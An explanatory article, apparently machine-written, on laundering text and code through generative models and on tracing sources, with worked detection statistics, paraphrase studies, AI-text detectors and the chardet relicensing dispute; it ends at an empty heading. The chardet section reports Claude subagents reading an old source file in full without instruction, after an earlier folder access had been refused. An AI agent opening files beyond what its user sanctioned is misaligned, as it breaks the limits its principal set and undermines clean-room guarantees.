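# Using generative models to hide where content came from, and how the source can be traced

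## What it means to launder content through a model

Laundering content through a generative model means passing a text, program, image or dataset through it in a way that hides the source, whether or not anyone intends to hide it. A generative model is software that produces new text, images or code from patterns it learned in existing material. In a hypothetical example, a reporter at a small paper spends two months investigating a county water contract and publishes a 1,200-word article about it. The next morning, the owner of another news site pastes her article into a chatbot, asks for a livelier version, and posts the result under the name of a made-up staff writer. The new version repeats none of her sentences in full, but it keeps her figures, the order of events and the three people she interviewed.

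When the reporter complains, she may have any of four questions in mind:

- Did this output come from that source?
- Was the source in the model's training data?
- Did a machine write the output?
- Was the use wrongful?

People who argue about such cases often confuse three questions: whether the output came from the source, whether the source was in the training data, and whether a machine wrote the output. The answers can differ. Here the output clearly came from the reporter's article, but the article was almost certainly not in the training data, because it was a day old and the chatbot's developer had finished training months before. A machine did write the output, but the reporter would have the same grievance if the owner had reworded the article by hand, and a detector of machine prose would then find nothing. If the reporter had used a chatbot to tidy her own draft, the detector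 might well flag both articles.

Whether the use was wrongful depends partly on facts that neither text contains, such as whether the two newspapers had a syndication deal. It also depends on whether the new text kept the original's expression or only its facts and ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* that a plaintiff in American law has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the new work is substantially similar in its protected expression. They treat the legality of training separately, and a developer can fail on either of two counts, by obtaining its copies unlawfully or by putting them to an impermissible use.

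Real cases resemble the invented one. Nota ran eleven AI-written news sites in American counties with little or no local press. It took them all down in April 2026 after local journalists recognized their own reporting in the coverage, according to Kalau (2026) in *Nota shut its eleven-site AI local news network in 2026*.

### Two ways into a model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Its developer trains it on a very large body of text by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Mukherjee and Chang quote OpenAI's description of GPT-4, its 2023 model, as pretrained "to predict the next token in a document", on public and licensed data that the company did not itemize. The usual measure of how well a model predicts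 a passage is its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, averaged over the passage, so a lower loss means better prediction.

Training mostly stores general patterns in a model's weights, such as grammar, common facts and habits of style, but it also stores some particular passages, an effect called memorization. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that training texts often get lower loss than comparable texts the model never saw, and many tests for training use look for that gap. After the first round of training, developers refine the model for particular tasks, a stage called post-training. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific assessment, describes this stage as a growing focus of efforts to improve models.

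Using the finished model, unlike training it, doesn't change its weights. The model continues the user's prompt token by token. The prompt can hold a ten-word question or an entire pasted article. Many chatbots also search the web and add what they find to the prompt, often without the user reading it.

A source can reach an output through the weights or through the prompt, and an investigator who mistakes one for the other will run the wrong test. For example, in January 2026 the New York Times published a review of Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her* by the freelancer Alex Preston, and a reader later noticed how closely it resembled Christobel Kent's review in the Guardian from August 2025. FlowingData's *Writer uses AI in New York Times book review* (2026) gives some of the overlap. Preston's review repeated Kent's "lazy Machiavellian Stefano" with only a comma added, and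 both reviews described the novel as a love song "to a country of contradictions". The Times added a note to the review, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times reportedly published book review of Watching Over Her* (2026) reproduces. According to the note, Preston said that an AI tool had added Guardian material to his draft and that he had failed to identify and remove it.

The Decoder's *The New York Times drops freelancer* reports that the tool went online and took the passages from Kent's review. If so, the source came in through the prompt rather than from memorized training data, and testing that data would not have shown the Times how the sentences got there. The side-by-side comparison and Preston's admission established the source. In TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use*, a Times spokesperson called his reliance on AI and unattributed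 work "a serious violation" of the paper's journalistic standards. That finding concerns professional conduct and leaves open whether the review infringed anyone's copyright.

### How the origin drops out

The simplest way to launder content is to give a model the source and publish the reworded, translated or ported version. In August 2025, Graphika, a company that investigates online influence campaigns, documented a large example in *Falsos Amigos*. It describes eleven web domains, ten of them active, that ran summaries and translations of articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN as if they were the sites' own work.

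The evidence that these articles came from CGTN was very strong. Every article ended with a reference box linking to the CGTN original, and the sites published on the same date and at the same time as CGTN. The evidence that a machine had written them was stylistic and somewhat weaker. It consisted of ornate stock phrases, many emojis, and closing lines aimed at "young global citizens and business innovators". Graphika rated it "very likely", which on its scale means 80 to 95 percent, that a machine had helped write most of the texts. The model's training data did not matter. Graphika could not attribute the network to a specific actor, though one domain's security certificate listed a state-owned company that CGTN had helped to found. If people close to CGTN ran the network, it deceived readers but did the broadcaster no harm.

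A source can also disappear when the user never supplied it. For example, a programmer asks for a sorting function, and the model reproduces one it memorized from a public repository without naming the author. (Deliberately drawing out memorized text is called extraction.) An investigator then has less to start from, because there is no pasted article or fetched page. But if the wording is intact, a search for matching text can still find the original.

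The third route, which Li and colleagues call data laundering, comes before training. A developer has protected works reworded without changing their meaning, trains its model on the rewrites, and can then say that it never used the originals. The model may memorize the rewrites, but an owner who tests it with the original text is using wording that was not in its training data. Mukherjee and Chang describe a longer version, which they call copyright laundering. In their scenario, one model learns from copyrighted works, its filtered outputs train a second model, whose outputs train a third, and eventually any overlap with a novel in the first collection looks like coincidence. They argue that this makes forensic detection "practically impossible", which is a strong claim to base on a hypothetical chain of models. They contrast it with a litigated case, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*,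 in which the court could still trace the headnotes of Westlaw, a legal research service, to the AI system at issue.

Finally, the content may come through mostly intact but lose its license or label. Bylines, photo credits and file metadata are easily lost. The loss matters more in software, because a copyleft license such as the LGPL requires modified versions to carry the same terms, and a model can output code without the notice that came with it. This route can also be combined with others. When the maintainer of chardet, a Python module, had a model rewrite it and replaced the LGPL with a permissive license, Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, considered whether a model can "launder source code in this way" to be a question for the courts.

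### Where the word comes from, and where it misleads

Mental Floss' *The Myth of How Al Capone Gave Us the Term 'Money Laundering'* rejects the popular story that the term comes from Capone's laundromats. It adds that the United States government washed money in the 1910s. In 1916, cleaning a hundred used banknotes by machine cost about $0.30, while printing new ones cost $1.30. O'Toole (2023), in *Antedating of Launder (Money)*, found the later, criminal sense in a Binghamton, New York, newspaper of December 13, 1969, which reported that organized crime used Swiss banks to "launder" its takings. Watergate reporting then brought the term into general use, according to the etymology *laundry / launder / money laundering / lavender* (2022).

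Writers on propaganda borrowed the word "laundering" years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Arjomand, in *Information Laundering and Globalized Media*, compares "dirty information" from intelligence services and fake-news profiteers with dirty money. German Marshall Fund's *Online Information Laundering* extends the comparison to the three stages of money laundering that bank investigators use. In placement, money enters the financial system, often through a shell company, and disinformation is posted from a throwaway social media account. In layering, the money moves between intermediaries until its origin can no longer be traced, and a rumor moves through reposts and citations of citations. In integration, the money becomes a respectable asset, and the rumor appears in a trusted newspaper. A generative model shortens the layering stage. The operators of the CGTN copies needed only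 a prompt, rather than a chain of intermediaries, to give an article a new voice.

The term "data laundering" has changed meaning, which can confuse people who search for it. Security Boulevard's *Data Laundering Poses Privacy, Security Risks* (2021) uses it to mean running stolen data through a legitimate business so that it looks authentic. The practice it describes doesn't involve rewriting anything to train a model.

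The main fault of the laundering metaphor is that it implies intent, since criminals launder money to hide a crime. By the available accounts, Preston did not know that his tool had taken Kent's sentences, and the programmer with the sorting function doesn't know there is anything to hide. Propaganda researchers had already partly allowed for this. The German Marshall Fund piece notes that banks and ordinary social media users can take part unknowingly, and a 2020 definition from NATO's strategic communications center, which Media Matters reproduces, says the first distortion can happen "intentionally or accidentally". But those accounts still begin with someone who produces a falsehood or propaganda, and with a model there may be no such person in the chain. A missing source is therefore no evidence that anyone meant to hide it, and an accuser who needs to show intent has to find evidence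 elsewhere, in prompts, messages or drafts.

Text also differs from money in that laundering can change how much of the original remains. A laundered dollar keeps its full value, but a reworded article may keep the argument and lose the phrasing, or keep only two distinctive sentences and an error copied from the original. Derivation is therefore a matter of degree, which affects how it can be proved. The word "laundering" also implies that the source is illicit, which isn't always the case. Someone who runs a public-domain sermon through a chatbot has obscured its origin but probably hasn't infringed any copyright.

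### What a positive test is worth

Most tests for whether a work was copied or used in training produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a hit. The true positive rate is the share of copied or used works that the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of other works that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Researchers often summarize a test's performance across all thresholds with the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that a random guilty item scores above a random innocent one, with ties counting half. Suppose three guilty works score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three innocent ones score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The guilty work scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairings, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, the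 AUC of a test based on loss fell from 1.000 to 0.539 when the training texts had been rewritten.

A test with a good AUC can still be poor, because AUC averages over thresholds that no editor or judge would accept. The true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 5%, is more useful for an accusation.

Even that figure does not give the chance that a particular accusation is right. Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 works, of which a developer really used 100, and the test catches 80% of used works with a 5% false positive rate. It flags 80 of the 100 used works. It also flags 5% of the other 900, which is 45. The publisher now has 125 accusations, and 45 of them, or 36%, are wrong. In general, if *p* is the share of tested works that the developer used, *T* the true positive rate and *F* the false positive rate, then

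share of accusations that are wrong = *F*(1 − *p*) / [*F*(1 − *p*) + *Tp*]

The result swings widely with *p*, as the same test shows on three different collections:

| Works really used, of 1,000 tested | True hits | False hits (expected) | Accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49.5 | 86% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 6% |

*p* is usually unknown, and it depends on how the accuser picked the works. A publisher who tests its whole back catalog may be in the top row. One who tests only books from a pirated collection that the developer is known to have downloaded is probably nearer the bottom. A stricter threshold reduces false hits. With a 1% false positive rate and the same 80% catch rate, the middle row would have 9 false hits instead of 45, and about 10% of its accusations would be wrong. But a stricter threshold normally misses more of the works that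 were used, and in the middle row the test already misses 20, which are among the 875 works it did not flag.

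## Comparing a rewritten text with its suspected source

An editor who receives a complaint like the reporter's usually has both articles, so she can compare them without testing any model. She first looks for possible sources, including ones the complaint doesn't name. Next she measures how much wording the two texts share, and then how much meaning. Finally, she compares their structure, facts and errors by hand. The measurements are quick and help her decide where to look, but the evidence that would persuade someone else usually comes from the hand comparison.

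### Finding candidate sources

Sometimes the examiner has only the suspect text and must search for a source, as when a journal editor doubts a submission that nobody has complained about. Even when someone has named a source, she should search for others, because both texts may be based on a third, such as a press release.

PAN, a yearly series of contests in text forensics, gives some idea of how well such searches work. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which language models wrote 200 scientific papers, each merged from two to four genuine ones, and teams were asked to find the originals among 100,000 papers. On average, the winning program put 85% of a generated paper's sources in its first ten results and 96% in its first hundred.

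Plain keyword search did surprisingly well. BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight, found 58% of the sources in its first ten results. A search by embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, found 45%. Greiner-Petter and colleagues think keyword search did well because the specialized vocabulary of physics and computer science often survives heavy paraphrasing. Models also tend to keep numbers unchanged, although a search on numbers alone found only 17% of the sources. The winning program combined keywords with embeddings and searched one sentence at a time, which worked better than searching with longer passages. An editor can do something similar with an ordinary search engine by searching for the unusual names, terms and figures in a single sentence.

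The 85% figure would probably be lower for other material. The organizers had chosen the 200 papers partly because they kept traces of their sources, and a lifestyle column has fewer rare terms than a physics paper. In a second collection, which wasn't selected this way, keywords and embeddings did about equally well (55% and 53%), and the organizers were unsure whether some papers still contained enough of their sources to count as plagiarism. Even in the selected set, every program failed on one paper. It discussed digital health tools, while its sources dealt with story-to-video production and a type of image-recognition model. The generative model had apparently made up the paper without using the sources it was given, so showing that someone pasted a source into a prompt doesn't prove that the output derives from it.

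### Measuring shared wording

The simplest measure is word-set similarity, or Jaccard similarity. It is the number of distinct words that both texts contain, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

One similarity measure runs from 0 to 1 and ignores word order. Three-word overlap, the share of the suspect text's three-word sequences that also occur in the source, takes order into account.

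Suppose the reporter wrote:

> The county paid the contractor $4.2 million for pipes that its own engineers had rejected in March.

The other site published:

> In March, county engineers turned down the pipes, yet officials still spent $4.2 million buying them from the supplier.

The first sentence has 16 distinct words and the second has 18. They share eight, so together they contain 16 + 18 − 8 = 26 distinct words, and the Jaccard similarity is 8/26, or 0.31. None of the second sentence's 17 three-word sequences occurs in the first. The table adds two more sentences for comparison.

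| Sentence compared with the reporter's | Jaccard similarity | Three-word overlap | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other site's version | 8/26 = 0.31 | 0 of 17 | Same |
| Her own sentence, with "rejected" changed to "approved" | 15/17 = 0.88 | 12 of 15 | Opposite |
| "In March, county engineers inspected the pipes before the $4.2 million repair." | 8/19 = 0.42 | 0 of 10 | Different |

An exact copy would have a Jaccard score of 1 and share all 15 three-word sequences with the source. The paraphrase shares none of them, and its Jaccard score is lower than that of an unrelated sentence about the same pipes. Six of the eight words it keeps are factual details: county, engineers, pipes, March and the two parts of the price. Jaccard similarity can even fall to zero when the meaning is unchanged, as with "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", a pair given in *Language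 Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025).

The loss is just as severe in longer texts. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which three language models paraphrased paragraphs from one scientific paper, and the results were inserted into another. A 2012 program that looks for matching word sequences found only 8% of the plagiarized text, and only 59% of what it flagged was plagiarized. On a collection from 2012, the same program found 35% of the plagiarized text, and 99% of what it flagged was plagiarized. A low wording score is therefore weak evidence against copying, but a long or odd run of shared words, such as the "lazy Machiavellian Stefano" of the Times review, is still strong evidence for it. Because the program can also flag text that was not plagiarized,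 the examiner should read every match.

A platform that checks only wording is also easy for rewriters to fool. *央视揭秘“AI洗稿”产业链* (央视新闻 [CCTV News], 2026), a report on the "AI article-washing" business, describes the case of a man surnamed Zhang, which prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district made public in July 2026. Early in 2024, Zhang bought software that rewrote popular articles. He could set how much the new version repeated the old one, and a prosecutor said that a lower setting improved the odds of passing an originality check. Zhang recruited 1,099 account holders, who posted the articles and marked them as "original" and "first published". Between March and May 2024, the platform paid more than 18,000 yuan in subsidies for original writing, or about 16 yuan per account.

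The police noticed the scheme because many articles with similar headlines, such as "What kind of people live long?", appeared on the platform on the same day. Comparing one article with one source would not have revealed this pattern. The court convicted Zhang of defrauding the platform, gave him a suspended six-month sentence and fined him 5,000 yuan. The platform banned all 1,099 accounts. CCTV's report mentions no claim by the people who wrote the original articles.

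### Measuring shared meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists position by position and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths as vectors. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of positions or more.

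In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) asked four small open models to rewrite 1,800 human texts, including news articles and stories, keeping the meaning but changing the wording. The average Jaccard similarity in wording between a text and its rewrite was 0.46, which is higher than in the pipe example partly because longer texts share more common words. The average similarity in meaning was 0.89.

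A similarity score like 0.89 means little by itself, because two independently written articles about the same event may also score high. In the 2025 contest, the best embedding method found 82% of the plagiarized text, ten times as much as the word matcher, but roughly half of what it flagged was not plagiarized. To test for false positives, the organizers had a model paraphrase some paragraphs of the second paper in about a fifth of the pairs, without borrowing anything from the first. Greiner-Petter and colleagues found that one embedding method flagged these paragraphs at twice the rate of the plagiarized ones. They suspect that it couldn't distinguish copying from a shared topic, since they had deliberately paired papers on similar topics.

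An examiner can guard against this by using the same software to score pairs of texts in which neither was copied from the other. In the water-contract case, she might compare the reporter's article with three other outlets' independently written reports on the contract. If those pairs score between 0.80 and 0.86, a score of 0.87 for the suspect article is weak evidence, while 0.96 would justify a closer look. A threshold from another study is not an adequate substitute, since most of the programs that teams built for the 2025 papers failed almost completely on the 2012 collection.

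### Comparing structure, facts and errors by hand

Outlining both texts makes them easier to compare by hand. The format that Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) developed to train a detector in *IdeaLens* also suits this purpose. Each item gives a passage's role, such as reporting or evaluating an event, and briefly describes its content in new words. The examiner can then see whether the same points come in the same order. She should match items rather than paragraphs, because one plagiarized paragraph may merge several from the source, and several may expand a single one (*Overview of PAN 2026*, 2026).

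She then has to judge how strongly each shared item suggests copying, which depends on how likely an independent writer would have been to include it. Any reporter who read the water contract would give its price, so the price is almost no evidence. Chronological order is only slightly better. The three interviews are much stronger evidence, especially if all three people say that nobody from the other site ever called them. An odd choice, such as opening with a retired plumber's flooded basement, also counts.

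Shared errors are often the best evidence. Suppose the contract runs until 2032, the reporter wrote 2031 by mistake, and the other site also has 2031. Someone working from the contract would be unlikely to make the same mistake. The examiner still has to check whether the wrong year appeared anywhere earlier, since both writers could have taken it from the county's press release. A correct year on the other site doesn't rule out copying, because the model or its user may have fixed the mistake.

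The record should also note differences. A fourth interview that the reporter never conducted would suggest that the other site did some of its own reporting, and the complaint might then cover only part of the article. This method relies on comparing facts or structure. A research paper can take another paper's central idea without sharing either, and tracing that idea requires other evidence.

### How well readers do without the source

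Machine paraphrase can be hard for readers to recognize. *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test using GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Fifty participants judged whether single paragraphs were original or machine-paraphrased. They were right 53% of the time on GPT-3's paraphrases, where guessing would give 50%, and 82% of the time on the output of an older tool that swapped in synonyms. PlagScan, a commercial plagiarism checker, did no better than chance on GPT-3's text.

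But the participants never saw an original next to its paraphrase, which made their task much harder than an editor's. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 rewrote two sentences about a charity tennis match but kept the date, the venue, and eleven words in a row. Anyone with both versions would see the overlap at once.

Results in newer studies vary widely with the readers and the texts. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five people who often wrote with language models caught 92.7% of AI-generated articles and wrongly flagged only 3.3% of human ones. Four people without that experience flagged 56.7% of the AI articles and 52.5% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) found that experts were right 87.6% of the time on about 9,000 examples in nine languages. Knowing the subject may not be enough, since the urologists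 in *Confidence without consensus?* scored 49.3% on human and AI abstracts of the same studies.

Human text that a model has rewritten seems to be harder to spot than text a model wrote from scratch. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) showed 214 regular LinkedIn users human-written posts, some of which a model had refined. The users were right about whether a model had refined a post 49% of the time, and tended to assume a human author when unsure. Joos and colleagues did not select people who write with models every day, and such people might have done better.

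### Why an AI detector answers a different question

A detector of machine-generated text analyzes only the wording, and it may miss the rewritten copy of the reporter's article. Neither the detector nor a watermark would identify the source.

Perrone and Romano built *ARB* to measure how detectors handle rewriting. Besides rewriting the human texts, each model wrote new texts on the same topics and then rewrote those as well. Perrone and Romano set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the human originals. The two best detectors, both of which look at how predictable the wording is to a language model, caught these shares:

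| Text | FastDetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| A model wrote it from a topic | 91% | 94% |
| A model wrote it, then rewrote it | 78% | 83% |
| A human wrote it, then a model rewrote it | 31% | 15% |

The detectors missed most of the texts in the bottom row, which is the row that matters for laundering. Perrone and Romano caution that the models changed the human texts more than they changed their own, so human origin may not explain the whole gap. The study also used only small open models, and larger ones might give different results.

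Pangram 4, a commercial detector, catches far more rewriting, but it also flags many texts that a model has only lightly edited. In the *IdeaLens* evaluation, it flagged 94% of one set of human essays after a model had rewritten them and kept the content, and 55% after a model had made only minor corrections. An editor who treated a flag as proof of plagiarism would accuse many people who had used a model to proofread. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, distinguish four levels of AI involvement, from none to full generation, and attribute the content of a lightly polished text to its human author. That seems right, so the examiner needs to know what the model did to the text as well as whether someone used one.

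IdeaLens estimates whether a human or an AI came up with a document's ideas, meaning its claims, events and organization, regardless of who wrote the words. Rajendhran and colleagues trained it on outlines of about a million web documents, so that it had to rely on content instead of style. When a model wrote documents from detailed human outlines, IdeaLens flagged 7% of them as AI, compared with 92% for Pangram 4. The researchers also had people write 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories. IdeaLens flagged 68% of those as AI, compared with 8% for Pangram 4.

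Even a perfect version of IdeaLens could not show the reporter whose ideas the other site's article used. Those ideas came from a human, so the correct answer would be "human", without identifying the person. If a prose detector also flagged the article, the two results together would indicate human ideas in machine wording, but the reporter would get the same results for her own draft after a chatbot had tidied it. Rajendhran and colleagues warn against treating their detector's output as conclusive evidence of AI use.

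General-purpose models can now detect both AI prose and AI ideas without special training. *Frontier models need only one text* (December 1, 2026) reports that the strongest models rival Pangram 4.1 at spotting AI prose. One of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 90% accuracy at spotting AI ideas, compared with 87% for IdeaLens. Some can also name the company whose model wrote a text, or the human author, although they do less well with little-known writers. An editor could use such a guess to look for candidate sources, but she would still have to find the earlier article and compare the two.

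## Judging whether rewritten code was copied

An examiner can compare two programs much as she compares two articles, by looking for shared wording, structure and mistakes. However, innocent resemblance is more common in code, because programs that do the same job have to accept the same inputs and follow the same technical standards, and their programmers often use the same stock constructions. If the code is found to be copied, the original's license may also govern the new program, a consequence that a finding of copying lacks in journalism.

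Open-source licenses are either permissive or copyleft. A permissive license, such as the MIT license, lets people do almost anything with the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. A copyleft license requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. Both kinds rely on copyright, so they bind only people who copy the code or make a derivative work, which incorporates protected expression from the original. They don't bind someone who writes an equivalent program independently. Ronacher, a programmer, points out that copyleft has also relied on rewriting being slow. Complying with the license used to be easier than rewriting a large program, but a model removes most of that work.

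### The clean room, with people and with a model

The traditional way to show that code was written independently is to use a clean room. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, gives the most famous example, Compaq's 1982 clone of the BIOS, the built-in program that starts an IBM PC. One team studied the BIOS and wrote a specification of what it did. Another team, which was not supposed to have seen IBM's code, wrote a new program from the specification.

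*512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission* (Gregg and Koustenis, 2026) explains that the American copyright statute contains no "clean room defense". A clean room instead produces dated evidence against the two things a plaintiff has to prove, copying and substantial similarity. In the leading case, *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), an Altai employee had copied code into the company's product. Altai locked the original code away, excluded that employee, and gave the rewrite to programmers who had never worked on the version containing copied code. The appeals court found no copyright liability for the rewritten program.

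When a model does the second team's work, an examiner has to find out who saw the original, what was in the model's prompt or working files, and what the model learned in training. The person who writes the specification may know the original so well that they copy its structure into it without noticing. This can also happen in clean rooms staffed by people, and a lawyer can check for it by reading the specification.

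The working files are a newer problem because a coding agent, a model that can run commands and open files, may find the original code by itself. Telling the agent not to look is much less reliable than blocking its access, so the examiner needs a list of everything it opened.

A model's training is even harder to account for. A human programmer can testify that she never saw the original code, but nobody can credibly claim that a model trained on public code wasn't trained on a popular open-source program. In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker suggests that a model can act as a neutral party between the people who know the old code and the people who write the new code. That would require a model that hadn't learned the old code, and how far a developer can guarantee this in advance is a separate question.

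Dan Blanchard, who maintains chardet, asked Claude, the Anthropic model that had rewritten chardet for him, to describe the old program without opening files or searching the web. By Blanchard's published account, Claude explained the main components and how they worked together, but it left out several parts, got one formula wrong, and made up names for three states that the real code identifies only by number. He concluded that Claude understood the architecture thoroughly but didn't hold a reliable copy of the code. That seems fair, although asking for a general description doesn't test whether a model can reproduce a particular function word for word. Blanchard also considers source code in the prompt much riskier than source code in the training data, because the model has the exact text available while it writes.

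### One function in two languages

A small invented example shows what code-comparison tools can detect. Suppose a library publishes this Python function, which puts titles in shelf order:

```python
ARTICLES = ["the", "a", "an", "der", "die", "dsa", "le", "la"]

def sort_key(title):
    words = title.lower().split()
    if words[0] in ARTICLES:
        words = words[1:] + words[:1]
    out = []
    for w in words:
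        if w.isdigit():
            w = w.zfill(7)
        out.append(w)
    return " ".join(out)
```

It moves a leading article to the end and pads numbers with zeros, so "The 39 Steps" becomes "0000039 steps the". The author has mistyped the German article "das" as "dsa". A few weeks later, a company publishes this JavaScript function:

```javascript
const SKIP = new Set(["the", "a", "an", "der", "die", "dsa", "le", "la"]);

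function shelfName(name) {
  const [first, ...rest] = name.toLowerCase().split(" ");
  const parts = SKIP.has(first) ? [...rest, first] : [first, ...rest];
  return parts
    .map(p => (/^\d+$/.test(p) ? p.padStart(7, "0") : p))
    .join(" ");
}
```

JPlag, a tool that universities use to catch copied programming assignments, reduces each program to a sequence of tokens that record the kind of each statement, ignoring layout and variable names. If the company had kept the Python and only renamed `words` and `title`, the two sequences would be identical. Copydetect and the widely used plagiarism checker MOSS both use winnowing, which turns short overlapping runs of code into numbers and compares a sample of them. These tools are good at finding code that someone has copied and lightly disguised, but they work best within one programming language. Here the loop has become a `map` call and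 the `if` has become a conditional expression, so little would match even if a tool could read both languages.

When the examiner runs both functions, each turns "Der Prozess" into "prozess der", but the typing error makes each turn "Das Boot" into "das boot" instead of "boot das". The shared error is strong evidence of copying, as the wrong year was in the water-contract story.

It doesn't settle whether the company infringed copyright. For that, American courts commonly use the abstraction-filtration-comparison test from *Altai*. Abstraction means describing the original at several levels, from its general purpose down to its individual lines. Filtration removes whatever copyright doesn't protect at each level, such as ideas, standard techniques, and anything the task or an outside standard requires. Comparison means checking how much of the remainder appears in the other program.

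| Level | In the Python function | Left after filtration? | In the port? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Put titles in shelf order | No, it is an idea | Yes |
| Method | Move a leading article, pad numbers | No, it is ordinary practice | Yes |
| Organization | Split, move, pad, rejoin | Hardly, the method dictates most of it | Yes |
| Details | Which eight articles, seven digits | A little, since the author chose them | Yes |
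| Wording | Names, loop, statements | A little | Mostly no |

A court would probably find too little in the function to protect, even though the company almost certainly copied it. The typing error is strong evidence of where the code came from, but it isn't creative expression. In a larger program, the organization would matter more. An author who divides a task among forty modules makes many free choices about what each one does and what passes between them, and a port can keep all of those choices while changing every line.

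### chardet 7.0

chardet guesses a file's character encoding, the scheme that determines which numbers stand for which letters. It gets over 130 million downloads a month. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by translating a Mozilla library into Python, and it inherited the LGPL from that code. Blanchard took over its maintenance in 2012. Three years later, the license kept chardet out of the standard library, the set of modules that comes with Python. On March 2, 2026, Blanchard released version 7.0.0, which Claude had rewritten in five days, under the MIT license.

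Pilgrim had left the public internet in 2011 but returned two days after the release to object. In the statement Corbet quotes, he said the LGPL still applied because the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the old code and hadn't used a clean room. He also said that adding a "fancy code generator" gave them no new rights. *You never actually own a project*, a blog post on the dispute, agrees with him.

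Blanchard admitted that he had worked on the old code for more than a decade. He argued that a clean room is only a means of producing independent code, and that he could measure that independence directly. He said he had started in an empty repository "with no access to the old source tree", had told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code, and had reviewed every part of the result. JPlag had measured at most 1.29% similarity with the previous release.

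The claim about access was wrong. Willison noticed that the plan for the rewrite, which Blanchard had published with the code, showed Claude consulting an old file called `charsets.py`. Blanchard later released the transcripts of every session and a log of each time the model opened old source code. On the first day, one of Claude's subagents (helper processes that handle part of a task) tried to list the folder containing the old program, and he refused permission. Between February 25 and 27, however, Claude read old source code on four occasions:

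- Blanchard told it to fetch `charsets.py`, so that the new version would classify encodings the same way.
- He told it to look at two files used in preparing training data, for their mappings and substitutions.
- He asked for a speed comparison, and Claude opened the old `__init__.py` to check what parameters the functions took.
- Without any instruction to do so, subagents read all of `universaldetector.py`, which has about 567 lines and contains parts of the original Mozilla design.

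Blanchard calls the last of these the kind of exposure he was trying to avoid. In his defense, he had committed the complete detection engine two days earlier, and the session dealt only with compatibility with older versions. He also points out that `git blame`, a command that shows who last changed each line, attributes 510 of the file's lines to him and 32 to Pilgrim. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the command would attribute to Blanchard any line of Pilgrim's that he had only reformatted. His finding that no line of version 7.0.0 traces back to Pilgrim has a similar limit, since the command can follow copied lines but not paraphrased ones.

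#### What the 1.3% measures

The similarity figure holds up at its origin, but it needs some explanation. Blanchard's later account gives 1.30% instead of 1.29%, a trivial difference, along with an average of 0.04%. It also gives the results for earlier pairs of releases, which make a useful control:

| Releases compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity | Is the later one derived from the earlier? |
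|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% | Yes |
| 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 | 36.51% | 44.49% | Yes |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% | Yes |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% | Disputed |

The average is nearly useless here. Between 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 it fell to 3.30% because Blanchard had added a great deal of other material, although the detection code hadn't changed and he himself calls 6.0.0 a derivative. The maximum is better because it is the larger of the two programs' matching shares. For 7.0.0, JPlag matched 47 of roughly 3,600 tokens, or 1.30%. Blanchard prints all three matching passages, which consist of import statements, the setup of a command-line tool, and a false match between a list of language codes and some unrelated assignments.

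So the figure is good evidence that version 7.0.0 contains no lightly edited copy of version 6.0.0, but it can't rule out a deeper rewrite. Corbet observes that a version of chardet translated into Lisp would also score very low, and most people would still call it derived. The drop to 44% between versions 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 also shows that ordinary maintenance can remove much of the similarity JPlag detects between related versions.

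When Blanchard ran Copydetect file by file, the highest match, 59%, came from a three-line file that almost every Python package contains. The old `universaldetector.py`, which the subagents had read in full, matched 10% of a new file. Most of that overlap was routine, but part was a table of equivalent encodings. Blanchard says that anyone could arrive at such a table independently from the Unicode specification. That may be true, but his log shows that the subagents extracted a table of encoding names from the old file. If that is the same table, as it appears to be, Claude copied it. The table would probably still be excluded at the filtration step, because it records technical facts that a compatible program needs.

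#### Whether the structure survived

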